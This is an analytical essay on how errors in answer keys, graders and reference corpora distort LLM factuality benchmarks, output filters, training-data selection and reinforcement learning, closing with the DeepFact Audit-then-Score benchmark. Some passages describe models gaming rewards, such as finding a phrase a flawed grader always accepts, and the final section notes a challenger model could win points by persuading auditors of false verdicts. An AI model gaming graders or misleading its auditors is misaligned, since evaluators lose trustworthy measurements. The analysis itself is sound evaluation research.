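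Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting currently leads Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference implies that it answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It must have declined the remaining 9% or answered them only partly.

The benchmark also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread as the share of answers that are false. Artificial Analysis defines it as

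incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted).

The rate leaves out correct answers and measures how often a model answers wrongly instead of declining. For Fable 5.2 it is about 12/21, or 57%, although only about one in eight of its answers was incorrect. Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest rate, 4%, and a small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third lowest, 8%. A model that knows very little can still get a low rate by declining nearly everything it doesn't know, so the rate makes sense only alongside accuracy.

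Errors in the answer key affect accuracy, net score and hallucination rate by different amounts. Suppose a model is always right and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. Its accuracy is 97%. Its net score is 94, because for each wrong reference answer the model misses one point and loses another. Its hallucination rate is 100%, because its only failures are true answers marked "incorrect".

For a more realistic case, suppose that 3% of AA-Omniscience's reference answers are wrong and that Fable 5.2 gave the true answer to all of those questions. Its real accuracy would be 82%, its net score 73 and its hallucination rate 50%. The 3% is an illustration, since Artificial Analysis doesn't say in its methodology how many errors it corrected or how many it thinks are left.

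The effect carries over into the company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, where accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% and one minus the hallucination rate for 5%. A model that knows 99% of the answers and declines to answer the rest would have a hallucination rate of zero with a perfect answer key. If 3% of the reference answers were wrong, its rate would be about 75%, and it would lose about 4 points on the index, nearly all of them through the hallucination rate. Including the rate in the index encourages caution in today's models, but as models approach perfect accuracy, the rate will increasingly measure the quality of the key.

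Penalties don't change the ranking if every model attempts every question, because the net score is then simply 2A − 1 (times 100). They can change it when some models decline. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, and compare two models that never give a false answer:

- The first knows 90% of the answers, including 90% of those to the wrongly keyed questions, and declines the rest. Its accuracy is 87.3% and its net score 84.6.
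- The second knows 88% of the answers to the correctly keyed questions and declines everything else, including all the wrongly keyed questions. Its accuracy and its net score are both 85.4.

The first model is more knowledgeable and accurate, but the second has the better net score. This could easily happen, because many reference answers are wrong on questions where sources conflict, and a cautious model is more likely to decline those questions. Penalizing wrong answers still makes sense, since a false answer does more harm than admitting ignorance. But a benchmark with penalties needs a more accurate answer key than one without them.

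Artificial Analysis publishes only some of the questions, so it can also check for memorisation by comparing scores on the public and private ones. Across 86 models tested when version 1.1 launched in October 2026, the two scores had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average, which shows that the two sets are about equally hard. The public questions were too new for most models to have trained on them, so the comparison will be more useful for models released next year.

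### Errors by the automatic grader

A model can also lose a point when the reference answer is right and the grader makes a mistake. If the grader rejects a share *f* of the answers that match the key and accepts a share *g* of those that don't, the reported score is

A(1 − f) + (1 − A)g.

When Wei and colleagues checked SimpleQA, their grader rejected 15 of 959 correct answers, so its false rejection rate, *f*, was about 1.6%. With that grader and an answer key with 3% errors, a model that is always right would score 95.5%, losing 3 points to errors in the key and 1.5 to the grader.

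Graders are less reliable with longer answers. In *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) took correct answers and had a language model write four increasingly false versions of each. In one example, the first version changes the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and by the last version, the colonies have gained independence from Spain instead of Britain. A good grader should give each version a lower score than the one before.

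Methods that split the answer into claims and compare each with the reference did this better than a language model asked for a direct judgment. Gharsallah and colleagues also cite earlier work in which language models missed deliberately inserted errors in more than half of cases on average. A grader that overlooks small errors raises scores, whereas SimpleQA's grader lowered them by rejecting correct answers. The experiments date from 2025, and newer graders may do better. They are also weak evidence about grading a single name or date, which is much easier.

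Someone has to read a sample of the rejected answers to separate grader errors from reference errors. If a rejected answer matches the reference, the grader made a mistake. If it doesn't match but is true, the reference is wrong. Reviewers should also read some accepted answers, since either kind of error can inflate a model's score.

The grader's instructions can keep errors in the answer key separate from the grader's own judgments. For Humanity's Last Exam, Artificial Analysis uses the benchmark's official instructions, which tell the grader not to solve the problem or argue for a different answer, only to judge whether the model's answer matches the key. A grader that follows them passes every error in the key on to the score. This is preferable because an auditor can find and correct those errors. If the grader sometimes overrules the key, the auditor can't tell from the scores how good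 the key is.

Scores can also change when the grader changes but the answer key doesn't. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the graders for three of its benchmarks, including AA-Omniscience and Humanity's Last Exam, with GPT-5.6 Luna. On SciCode, a programming benchmark, the testing program had been failing correct code that took longer than 60 seconds to run, so in September the company raised the limit to 300 seconds and regraded the results.

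### What to report with a score

One benchmark name can cover several keys. A score on "Humanity's Last Exam" could refer to the 2,500 questions of April 2025, the 2,158 text-only ones that Artificial Analysis used, a dated release of HLE-Rolling, the corrected set by Zhai and colleagues, or HLE-Diamond, a refined selection of 1,000 questions. An evaluator should give the version and date of the key, along with the grader and its instructions. Scale Labs names its grader and publishes the instructions because different graders can disagree on edge cases.

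Scale also reports a 95% confidence interval for each score and ranks a model below another only if their intervals don't overlap. Five models with scores from 44.3% to 46.5% therefore share second place. This sensibly guards against reading too much into small differences, but the intervals reflect only the limited number of questions. Adding questions would narrow the intervals without reducing the distortion from a 5% error rate in the answer key.

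The estimated key error rate therefore needs its own line in the report, with its own margin. Suppose a model scores 93.1% on 1,000 questions, which gives a sampling margin of about 1.6 points, and an audit estimates that 5% of the reference answers are wrong. Rearranging the formula gives the model's accuracy on the correctly keyed questions:

a = (A − em) / (1 − e).

The accuracy is 98.0% if the model never repeats the key's mistakes and 95.4% if it repeats half of them. The auditor can use the same audit to narrow this range by counting how often the model gave the same wrong answer as the key. If it did so on three of 30 wrongly keyed questions, *m* is probably between 2% and 27%, and the accuracy is between 96.6% and 97.9%, before allowing for the sampling margin and the uncertainty in the 5%. The auditor should count separately for each model, since a difference in *m* between models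 can put the wrong one first.

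## How reference errors spread when a corpus is used to filter text or train models

A wrong reference answer in a benchmark distorts a score but doesn't change the model. Companies and researchers also use reference corpora to filter text and train models. A filter can check a chatbot's claims against a corpus and delete unsupported ones before users see them. Developers can compare text with a corpus to select training data, or reward a model during training for giving answers that agree with the corpus. Correcting the reference fixes a filter at once, but a model that has learned an error may keep it until retrained.

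### Filtering a model's answers

Suppose a chatbot's answers contain 1,000 claims, of which 900 are true. A filter deletes every claim that a reference corpus doesn't support. The corpus supports 85% of the true claims and 3% of the false ones.

| | Kept | Deleted |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 765 | 135 |
| False claims | 3 | 97 |

The filter removes nearly all the false claims, so 99.6% of the claims users see are true, up from 90%. But 135 of the 232 claims it deletes (58%) are true. Gaps in the corpus cause far more wrong decisions here than its errors do. Halving the rate of wrongly supported claims would remove one or two more false claims, while halving the rate of missing support would keep about 67 more true ones.

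If *t* is the share of claims that are true, *c* the share of true claims that the corpus supports, and *w* the share of false claims that it wrongly supports, the share of deletions that are true is

t(1 − c) / [t(1 − c) + (1 − t)(1 − w)].

The share of deleted claims that are true rises as models improve. If 98% of the chatbot's claims were true, the same filter would delete 147 true claims and 19 false ones, so 89% of the deleted claims would be true. The filter might still be worthwhile for drug doses, where one false claim can do serious harm, but hardly for a film summary.

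### "Contradicted" and "not found"

The filter in this example treats *contradicted* and *not found* claims alike. A claim is contradicted if the corpus contains a statement that can't be true at the same time. It is not found if the search turns up nothing that confirms or contradicts it, so it may still be true.

*It's All Training* (2026), which introduces a set of training text called SYNTH, tested what several small language models knew about 500 subjects and checked each claim against the subject's Wikipedia article. For one model, OLMoE, the article supported 33.1% of the claims, contradicted 7.0%, and left 59.9% unsettled. A filter that deleted every unsupported claim would remove about two-thirds of OLMoE's claims, while one that deleted only contradicted claims would remove 7% but keep some unsettled claims that are false.

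Suppose the corpus in the first example contradicts 60 of the 100 false claims and, because of its own errors, nine of the 900 true ones. Deleting only the contradicted claims removes 69, of which 13% are true. But 40 false claims remain, and the share of true claims rises only to 95.7%. For many purposes, it is better to delete the contradicted claims and mark the others that lack support as unconfirmed. That would mark 163 claims, 126 of them true, and readers could decide which were worth checking.

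A filter that deletes claims it can't find in its corpus removes correct claims about obscure subjects most often. *AFCS* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) searched a copy of Wikipedia for the answers to the 1,000 SimpleQA Verified questions. It found no source article for 224 questions, and for another 221 it found the article but couldn't verify the answer in it. A filter that consulted only those articles would delete correct answers to all 445. The rate should be lower for ordinary questions, because SimpleQA's are unusually hard. A filter that also searched other pages might find some of the missing answers.

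If the corpus in the first example supported only 55.5% of the true claims, the filter would delete about 400 of them, and 81% of the claims it deleted would be true. With 95% support, which may be realistic for famous people, it would delete 45 true claims, or 32% of its deletions. Models also tend to make more mistakes about obscure subjects, so more of the deletions about those subjects may be justified. But at 55.5% support, the filter would still remove almost half of the true claims about them.

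Recent events, like obscure subjects, may be missing from the corpus, but an outdated corpus can also contradict true claims about them. For example, an encyclopedia saved in 2022 would contradict the true claim that India has the most people. Deleting only contradicted claims therefore protects obscure subjects better than recent ones. For facts that change, the filter also has to compare the date of the page with the date the claim refers to.

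### Selecting text to train on

Developers can't train on every web page, so they try to select good ones. For GPT-3, released in 2020, OpenAI trained a classifier to distinguish ordinary web pages from a collection that included Wikipedia, books and pages that Reddit users had linked to. OpenAI then favoured pages that resembled the collection.

Gururangan, Card and colleagues criticised this method in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022). They rebuilt the classifier and ran it on articles from American high-school newspapers. It gave higher scores to newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, more urban areas with better-educated residents. The scores also didn't match other reasonable measures of quality, such as factual accuracy.

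A classifier that filters text by its resemblance to Wikipedia scores style and doesn't check claims. It can therefore accept a hoax written in encyclopedic prose and reject an accurate account written in informal English. Errors in individual Wikipedia articles hardly affect which texts it selects. The harm is that models are trained on less of what some people write, including facts that only they have recorded.

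Later classifiers use other standards of good writing. The DCLM classifier learned from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms and from OpenHermes-2.5, a collection of instructions and answers. Another classifier scores a page's educational value from 0 to 5. *It's All Training* applied it to 100 documents from each of several collections. SYNTH, which language models wrote mostly from Wikipedia articles, averaged 2.23, and a copy of Wikipedia averaged 1.64. The two samples covered different articles. Still, rewriting an article doesn't make its facts more accurate, so the higher score isn't evidence that SYNTH is more truthful.

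Some current filters ask a model to find factual errors. In *AutoData*, Meng, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had language models write programs that select documents from a pool of 553 million. The programs could use features such as a document's length, its topic and how predictable its wording was. Google's Gemini 3 Flash also counted factual errors in about 4.5 million documents. It was instructed to list only claims it was confident were wrong, quote each one and explain the mistake. The instructions exempted "outdated-but-once-true statements, unless clearly wrong today".

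This exemption makes sense for training text. A 2015 news report that calls China the most populous country was correct when it was published, and deleting every such report would remove much of the history that a model should learn. But a model trained on these reports may learn the old fact as current, especially if the text has no date.

The instructions also state that false positives are worse than false negatives. Gemini therefore leaves a claim alone when it is unsure, while the output filter in the first example deletes whatever it can't confirm. This keeps true but obscure claims, but it also lets through any error that Gemini doesn't recognise. The instructions tell Gemini to rely on "general knowledge" and give it no documents to consult, so the reference corpus is whatever Gemini remembers. If Gemini learned a popular misconception, it will pass documents that repeat it and may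 flag documents that correct it.

Gemini found no errors in 72% of the documents and an average of 0.35 errors per document. Discarding every document with a flagged error would remove 28% of them, usually because of a single mistake in an otherwise useful text. Meng and colleagues instead gave the error count to the selection programs as one feature among several, and the two winning programs don't use it.

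In a separate test on the annotated documents, selecting by Gemini's three counts alone (factual errors, reasoning steps and reasoning errors) did slightly better than selecting by any other group of features. This is weak evidence that removing false statements helps, because the differences were tiny and the test didn't separate factual errors from the other two counts. The test also measured how well a small model predicted further text from the same pool, and a model can get better at that by learning the pool's mistakes.

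### Rewarding agreement with a knowledge source

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. To train for factuality, a developer can base the score on a knowledge source. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) finds that methods like FActScore and SAFE, which split an answer into claims and look each one up, are too slow to supply rewards during training.

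A model can also raise its share of supported claims by saying very little. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) describes a reward that counters this by adding credit for the number of supported claims and for relevance, which a language model judges. But rewarding each supported claim also encourages the model to choose details that the source happens to contain.

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025) defines factual correctness as consistency with reliable sources. It gives a whole response a reward of either 1 or 0, to make responses with any incorrect information less likely while preserving correct answers and admissions of ignorance. Because one rejected claim loses the whole reward, the treatment of claims missing from the source matters even more than in a filter. An answer with 20 true claims would earn the reward 82% of the time if the checker had a 1% chance of rejecting each claim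 because the source wrongly contradicted it. If the checker also rejected claims it couldn't find, and so rejected 15% of true claims, the answer would earn the reward only 4% of the time. The model would soon learn to give shorter answers about better-known things.

*Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids searching during training by preparing a checklist of facts for each question in advance, along with a separate model that scores truthfulness. This uses fewer resources, and an auditor can inspect the checklist before training starts, but any error in the checklist affects the reward every time the question comes up.

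### Training on wrong reference answers

For short answers, the usual method is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program compares each answer with an answer key. In a common version called GRPO, the model answers the same question several times. Each answer gets a reward *r* of 1 if it matches the reference and 0 if it doesn't, and training then raises or lowers its probability according to its advantage:

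advantage = (r − mean reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Suppose the reference answer is wrong and the model answers 16 times. If none of its answers match the reference, every reward and advantage is 0, and the model learns nothing from the question. If two answers match, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33. The two matching answers get an advantage of 2.65 and the other 14, including any correct ones, get −0.38, so training pushes the model towards the mistake.

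The harm from a wrong reference answer therefore depends on whether the model can produce answers that match it, as *DE-Venus* (2026) also points out. A random typing error usually just wastes a question. A popular misconception, or a Wikipedia mistake that was already in the model's training data, is more dangerous because the model will sometimes repeat it and be rewarded.

Shao and colleagues reported in 2025 that a mathematical version of Alibaba's Qwen, trained only on answers labelled incorrect, scored within 5% of the same model trained on correct answers when both were tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. This and other experiments that year seemed to show that models tolerate bad answer keys well. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu and Kang (2026) rechecked the "incorrect" answers with GPT-5 Pro and some manual checks,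 and excluded 16.4% of the data because the answers were correct. The original key had often listed only one of several valid answers, or the checking program had failed to recognise the same answer in another form.

Zhu and Kang then trained Qwen on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers. It scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than after training on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on two sets of competition problems. It did about as well as a model rewarded only for putting an answer in the required box. When they used random numbers as reference answers, the model became worse than before training, perhaps because it was rewarded only for accidental matches.

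The correct answers in the old data probably explain only part of the disagreement. In Zhu and Kang's results, the loss grew from 1.5 points with 10% wrong answers to 9.8 points with 100%. If it grows fairly evenly in between, making 16% of the answers correct would reduce the loss by only about 1.5 points.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, trained several models on different subjects and varied the share of wrong reference answers. They replaced correct answers with the model's own most common wrong answer, which should be an especially harmful error. With up to 30% wrong answers, most models did nearly as well as with none. Qwen kept improving in maths and science with as many as 70%. Meta's Llama got worse in those subjects once 50% were wrong, as did Qwen on graph problems.

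Llama received almost the same rewards in maths training whatever share of the answers was wrong. Rahman and colleagues conclude that it was memorising answers rather than learning to reason. After they trained a small Llama model on more mathematical text and then on worked solutions, it could learn even when 70% of the answers were wrong.

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies and argue that the kind of error matters more than its rate. Suppose the checker rewards wrong answers with probability ρ₊ and rejects correct ones with probability ρ₋, at random. The average difference in reward between correct and wrong answers then shrinks by a factor of

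J = 1 − ρ₊ − ρ₋.

If both probabilities are 40%, J is 0.2, so the signal is weak but still favors correct answers. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi cite, flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lowered a Qwen model's final score on MATH-500 only from 75.85% to 72.02%. At 50%, J is zero and the model learned nothing. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, however, so the formula doesn't predict every result.

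A wrong reference answer rewards the same mistake each time the question appears, so the error isn't random. Gupta and Joshi find that errors tied to particular questions tend to erode accuracy gradually or have a limited effect. The worst collapses happen when a model learns a trick that works on every question, such as an opening phrase that a flawed grader always accepts. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) studied graders of medical, legal and financial answers and found that a grader's average accuracy can also be a poor guide to the result of training.

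Most of these experiments involve maths, and they probably make models look more tolerant of reference errors than they would be with factual questions. The correct answers to a thousand algebra problems all reinforce the same few methods, while the wrong ones have less in common, so a model can still learn the methods. Facts offer much less of this protection, because learning when one judge took office doesn't help correct a wrong date for another.

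Real mistakes can also do more damage than artificial ones. Zhu and Kang took 600 training examples from BIRD, a dataset that pairs questions with database queries, and found 372 (62%) needed correction. They trained five models on the original examples and on the corrected ones, then tested them on a separate set that others had already corrected. The models scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower when trained on the original examples. If BIRD is at all typical, correcting a few hundred training examples is a good use of an expert's time.

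Some developers let the model supply the reference, for example by treating its most common answer to each question as correct. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained this way improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. Its majority answers became less accurate during training, and each round rewarded the new mistakes. Performance stabilised when the researchers left out the questions with wrong majority answers, but identifying those questions required knowing the correct answers.

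*DE-Venus* uses the model's answers more cautiously, to correct an existing answer key. Training starts with the original reference answers. The system later replaces one only if the model has converged on a different answer, gives it increasingly often, and gives it more often than the reference answer by a set margin. This should catch some real errors, but a model can also become steadily more confident in a misconception, so a person should review the replacements, at least for factual questions.

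### Training and testing on the same articles

A high score is especially hard to interpret when a model learns from the same articles that later serve as the reference. The SYNTH project started with about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Language models turned each passage into many questions and answers, and the team trained a family of small models on this text. The largest, Baguettotron-MoE, described 500 subjects from those articles, and a grader checked its claims against the same articles.

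Averaged over the subjects, the articles supported 46.3% of Baguettotron's claims and 33.4% of OLMoE's, although OLMoE had trained on about a hundred times as much text. This shows that Baguettotron learned a great deal of what the articles contain, but not that it is more truthful than OLMoE.

If an article has a wrong date, SYNTH repeats the date in many forms, Baguettotron learns it, and the grader marks it as supported. If OLMoE learned the right date elsewhere, the grader marks the right date as contradicted. Such errors probably explain little of the 13-point gap. If 3% of the supported facts were wrong, they would account for only about 1.4 of Baguettotron's 46 points.

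Facts missing from the articles matter more. OLMoE was trained on the wider web, so it can make true claims that an article leaves out, and these lower its score. Among claims that the articles either supported or contradicted, they supported 81.7% of Baguettotron's and 82.6% of OLMoE's. Baguettotron's lead therefore comes entirely from making more claims that the articles support or contradict, as one would expect of a model trained on them.

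The SYNTH team also tested both models on 600 Wikipedia articles that it hadn't used to make the training text. The table leaves out unsettled claims and cases where the model declined to answer.

| Model | Articles | Declined to answer | Supported claims among those the article settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baguettotron-MoE | Used for SYNTH | 20% | 82% |
| Baguettotron-MoE | Not used | 67% | 62% |
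| OLMoE | Used for SYNTH | 1% | 83% |
| OLMoE | Not used | 7% | 81% |

Baguettotron's accuracy fell sharply outside the articles it was trained on, while OLMoE's hardly changed. Baguettotron declined to answer questions on two-thirds of the unfamiliar subjects, probably because the team had deliberately included refusals and corrections in its training text. The paper concludes that SYNTH gives faithful recall of its sources rather than broader coverage. That could be what a company wants from a model trained on its own manuals, but a score on those manuals would be weak evidence that the model's other answers are accurate.

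The overlap is looser in the work of Wang and colleagues, who extracted 312.7 million facts from Wikipedia, trained existing models on text that restated them, and tested the models on questions other people had written. The smaller model's score on SimpleQA Verified rose from 3.95% to 6.17%. On PopQA, another set of factual questions, its accuracy rose from 25.1% to 38.2% for subjects whose Wikipedia pages had fewer than 100 views a month, and fell slightly for those with more than 10,000. The model evidently learned facts about obscure subjects and could use them to answer new questions. But since most SimpleQA questions also rely on Wikipedia, a mistake in it could enter both the training text and the answer key.

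Wang and colleagues had a language model check each extracted fact against its source passage, which caught some misreadings. Skipping the check lowered the score on SimpleQA Verified only from 6.17% to 6.00%. But the model gets 94% of that benchmark's questions wrong, so the benchmark is poorly suited to detecting a few more errors the model has learned.

Developers could measure inherited errors more directly by asking the model about facts that Wikipedia's editors have corrected since the developers saved their training copy. They would count how often the model gave the old version. A grader that still used the saved copy would mark all of those old answers correct.

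## Claims that a fixed answer cannot settle

Some claims have no single right answer, or have one that nobody knows yet. An evaluator who records a single answer for such a claim will mark some sound replies as wrong, and rechecking the sources won't correct the answer key.

### Why some claims stay unsettled

The simplest reason a fixed answer can't settle a claim is that the claim is vaguely worded. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), a proposal for standards of truthfulness for AI systems, gives the example "Mount Everest is the biggest mountain in the world". Everest is the tallest mountain but doesn't have the largest volume. Sources agree about the mountain, so consulting more of them won't show whether the claim is true, but replacing "biggest" with "tallest" will.

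Other answers depend on place. Full Fact found that several chatbots gave a rule from one of the UK's four nations as if it covered the whole country. The Open Data Institute, which tested models on questions about British public services, reports that Qwen3-32B described the Sure Start Maternity Grant as available in Scotland, where it isn't. That question named the place, so it had a right answer. If a question about the grant names no nation, a reference answer of "yes" also treats one nation's rule as if it applied across the UK. The question has to specify where the person lives, or the answer has to cover each nation.

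A claim's truth can also depend on how its terms are defined. Factcheck-Bench, a set of claims with verdicts, labels as true the claim that Lawson was first established in 1975. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) point out in *DeepFact* that the Japanese company dates from 1975 but the brand goes back to an American dairy store from 1939.

Sometimes a claim is clear but good sources conflict. For example, Our World in Data and Transparency International give different figures for perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties. Checking how each arrived at its figure could probably resolve the conflict, but until someone does, the reference answer depends on which source the annotator used.

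When scientists still disagree about a claim, no better record exists to settle it. SciFact, a set of scientific claims, labels as true the claim that ADHD medication doesn't increase the risk of serious cardiovascular events in young and middle-aged adults, and research from 2011 supports this. According to Huang and colleagues, newer studies with longer follow-up report a modest increase in cardiovascular disease. But those studies also count conditions such as high blood pressure, so they don't simply refute the older result. Changing the label to "false" would therefore be as misleading as keeping it as "true".

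Value judgments can also look like facts. Factcheck-Bench includes the claim that China's Olympic success has been remarkable since the 1980s and labels it false. An AI fact-checker called it true because China has won many medals. Huang and colleagues reviewed the claim and classed it as unverifiable because "remarkable" is a matter of opinion. An evaluator could instead ask how many medals China has won.

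Many claims have several of these problems. Whether minimum wages reduce employment depends on how high the wage is and which workers one counts, and economists who agree on both still disagree about the evidence.

### Alternatives to a single answer

If a question has more than one right answer, the key can list them all. For example, it could accept either 2014 or 2015 as the year John Lennon's Rolls-Royce was on show. This works less well for the year Lawson opened, because the name refers to two businesses. A key that accepts either 1939 or 1975 also passes a model that gives 1939 for the Japanese company, so the answer should have to specify the business.

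A range is a suitable reference answer when the evidence doesn't establish an exact quantity, as with the 160 to 162 days that SimpleQA Verified accepts for Bhagwati's term. The evaluator should make the range only as wide as the evidence supports, because a wider one would accept more wrong answers. The grader also needs a rule against models that answer with a very wide range.

When experts disagree, the key can record how many chose each answer. Suppose seven out of ten judge a claim true. If the key gives 0.7 points for "true" and 0.3 for "false", a model earns most by always answering "true", and it gains nothing by admitting doubt. Asking for a probability fixes this. If the claim has a 70% chance of being true and the penalty is the squared distance from the outcome, a model that answers *p* can expect a penalty of

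0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p².

If a claim has a 70% chance of being true, the model's expected squared error is lowest, at 0.21, when it answers 70%. The error rises to 0.25 for an answer of 50% and 0.30 for an answer of 100%. The 70% is hard to establish, however. A seven-to-three vote among experts isn't enough, since all seven may have relied on the same review article. An evaluator can test such probabilities only over many claims, by waiting to see whether about 70% of the claims assigned a 70% probability turn out to be true.

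Evans and colleagues suggest a related method for ambiguous claims, which is to weight each reading by how likely a listener is to understand it that way. If 90% of listeners took "biggest" to mean "tallest", the claim about Everest would score 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, or 0.9. Averaging such scores would let a few half-truths count for as much as an outright falsehood. To prevent this, they propose measuring the falsity of each claim as

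(1 − accuracy)<sup>a</sup>,

where a larger *a* puts more weight on severe falsehoods. With *a* at 1, two claims with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one obvious falsehood. With *a* at 3, it takes eight.

For questions that evaluators can't settle, Evans and colleagues would penalize overconfidence. They would fail a flat statement that a high minimum wage does not reduce employment, but pass a statement that it doesn't seem to reduce employment much in most places, though many people read the evidence differently. The reference then records how much confidence the evidence allows. A model could exploit this by adding caveats to everything. Evans and colleagues expect that annoyed users would discourage developers from building such a model, but benchmark scores don't reflect users' annoyance. The evaluator should therefore also take points off for hedging on settled questions.

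The usual practice is to exclude disputed items, as SimpleQA and FACTS Parametric do. This is right for pure value judgments. For the rest, it biases the test towards easy facts and can change which model looks better. Suppose 15% of the questions people ask in some field are disputed:

| | Settled questions | Disputed questions handled well | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 40% | 86.8% |
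| Model B | 93% | 80% | 91.1% |

A test that leaves out disputed questions can rank one model first even though another serves users better. An evaluator who excludes questions should report how many and why, and shouldn't present the score as accuracy for the whole field.

### The regress of checking

Even an undisputed reference answer needs support. Suppose it comes from an encyclopedia article, which cites a newspaper, which relied on a press release. Someone can always ask why the press release should be believed. Ancient sceptics argued that such a chain can only go on forever, return to an earlier claim, or stop at an unsupported one. The same problem applies to a reference corpus, because an evaluator can check it only against other sources, which also need checking.

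*Foundationalists*, among them Aristotle and Descartes, accept that the chain stops and look for a good place to stop it. For a reference corpus, this means tracing each answer to a record by somebody in a position to know. The recording industry's register of gold albums is an ideal stopping point, but few records are that secure. For example, officials later lowered Hurricane Katrina's official death toll. Descartes wanted foundations beyond doubt, but an evaluator can use only the fallible kind that many later foundationalists accept.

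*Coherentists* hold that beliefs support one another by fitting together, without any special starting points. They would have the evaluator search the corpus for contradictions, as CLAIRE did with Wikipedia, and compare it with other sources. The classic objection is that a consistent story can be false, for example when several sources have copied the same mistake.

The philosopher Susan Haack combines the two views by comparing knowledge to a crossword, in which an entry has to fit both its clue and the entries that cross it. Similarly, a reference answer is better supported if it matches the original record and fits what independent sources report.

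*Reliabilists*, following Alvin Goldman, judge a belief by whether the process that produced it usually yields true beliefs. They would ask how often the builders' procedure gives wrong answers. Measuring this requires some questions with known answers, which seems to restart the regress, but an auditor can rely on a small set of trusted facts because creating errors is much easier than finding unknown ones. For example, an auditor who changes a date in a well-documented sentence knows that the new sentence is false.

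None of these replies gives certainty, but an evaluator doesn't need it. A few wrong reference answers can reverse the ranking of two models only if the models' scores are close, even when nobody knows which answers are wrong. The reliabilist's question is therefore the most useful for interpreting a score, while the other two approaches help the corpus's builders lower the error rate.

### Institutions that rule on truth

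Somebody has to decide when to stop checking a claim, and that decision carries power if governments or companies act on it. Evans and colleagues propose institutions that would certify AI systems as truthful before release and rule on disputed statements afterwards. They acknowledge some resemblance to the "Ministry of Truth" in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*. In a politicized field, somebody might appoint judges who favor their side. Later rulings might follow the early ones as precedent, or rely on AI systems that the same judges had approved, so the bias could last for a long time. Accepted views could also become harder to challenge without anyone intending it.

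Evans and colleagues reply that some standards will probably develop anyway, so it is better to design them carefully. In their view, the rules should aim to prevent egregious untruths rather than make AI systems conform. A system should be free to express almost any opinion with suitable caveats. It could even say that the Earth is flat, if it added that nearly all scientists disagree. They regard a ban on an opinion, whatever its caveats, as a warning sign. Evaluators should base rulings on evidence rather than precedent and stay open to revising them. Where feasible, they could reverse a penalty if the claim turned out to be true.

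They also suggest several evaluating bodies, so that no single group controls the verdict, but concede that this makes it more likely that somebody captures at least one of them. A decentralized body modelled on Wikipedia might be harder to capture.

These proposals protect better against honest mistakes than against capture, because a captured body would also decide which caveats are suitable and which evidence justifies a review. Publishing the reference corpus with the reasons for each answer is a stronger protection, because critics can then show which rulings they dispute and repeat the evaluation with a different reference. They can't do this under the US purchasing rules, which require truthful models but name no corpus.

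### DeepFact

Huang and colleagues built a benchmark whose labels are meant to change. It contains 944 claims from 20 deep research reports, long documents that AI agents write after searching the literature. Checking a single claim can take hours.

Researchers first tested how well experts could check AI-written reports unaided. They recruited doctoral students in fields such as public health and control theory, and each student proposed research questions on topics they had published on. AI systems wrote reports in response, and each student chose the three reports they felt most confident about checking.

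About a quarter of the claims each expert received were hidden tests with known answers. For most of these, Huang and colleagues inserted an error into a real sentence from a report, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. The others were narrow claims that the cited source clearly supported. The experts knew there were hidden tests and that their full pay depended on passing them. When they later saw the test claims and how the team had made them, they agreed with 99.3% of the answers.

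Working alone, the experts were right about only 60.8% of the hidden claims, but their accuracy on an ordinary report could be higher because the hidden claims were mostly errors. Of the 143 hidden claims, 120 contained planted errors, so rejecting every claim would have scored 84%. If the experts correctly accepted all 23 supported claims, they caught 53% of the planted errors. At those rates, they would be right about 87% of the time on the benchmark's other claims, of which only 27% were unsupported, assuming that natural errors are as easy to spot as planted ones.

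Huang and colleagues still have good reason to call one-time expert labels unreliable. If experts miss nearly half of the false claims, a fact-checking system scored against their labels will lose points for correctly flagging the claims they missed.

Their alternative, Audit-then-Score, works as follows:

1. A model, the challenger, checks every claim and gives a verdict with reasons.
2. Where its verdict differs from the current label, it submits its evidence.
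3. An auditor compares this evidence with the reasons on file and changes the label if the challenger's case is stronger.
4. The team saves a new version of the benchmark and scores the challenger against it.

The same experts audited three AI agents, each stronger than the last. The experts' accuracy on the hidden claims rose to 80.4%, then 85.3%, then 90.9%. The project took more than 400 hours of expert time. On the test set, the three audits accounted for about a third of the experts' effort, because the number of claims that needed work fell from 621 in the first round to 182 in the last.

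Becoming more willing to reject claims can't fully explain the experts' improvement, since that alone would have raised them to 84% at most. But the experts saw the same claims several times, and no comparison group reviewed claims again without an agent's help, so some of the improvement may come from the extra time.

Besides "supported" and "contradictory", the benchmark has a useful label, "inconclusive", for claims where evidence is missing or conflicts without a clear resolution. But when Huang and colleagues score fact-checkers, they merge "inconclusive" and "contradictory" into "unsupported", so a system that calls an open question false gets the same credit as one that recognises it as open.

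### Persuading the auditors

Under Audit-then-Score, a model can raise its score by persuading the auditor to accept a false verdict. Each time the auditor accepts a challenge, the label changes to match the challenger's answer and the challenger gains a point, whether or not that answer is true.

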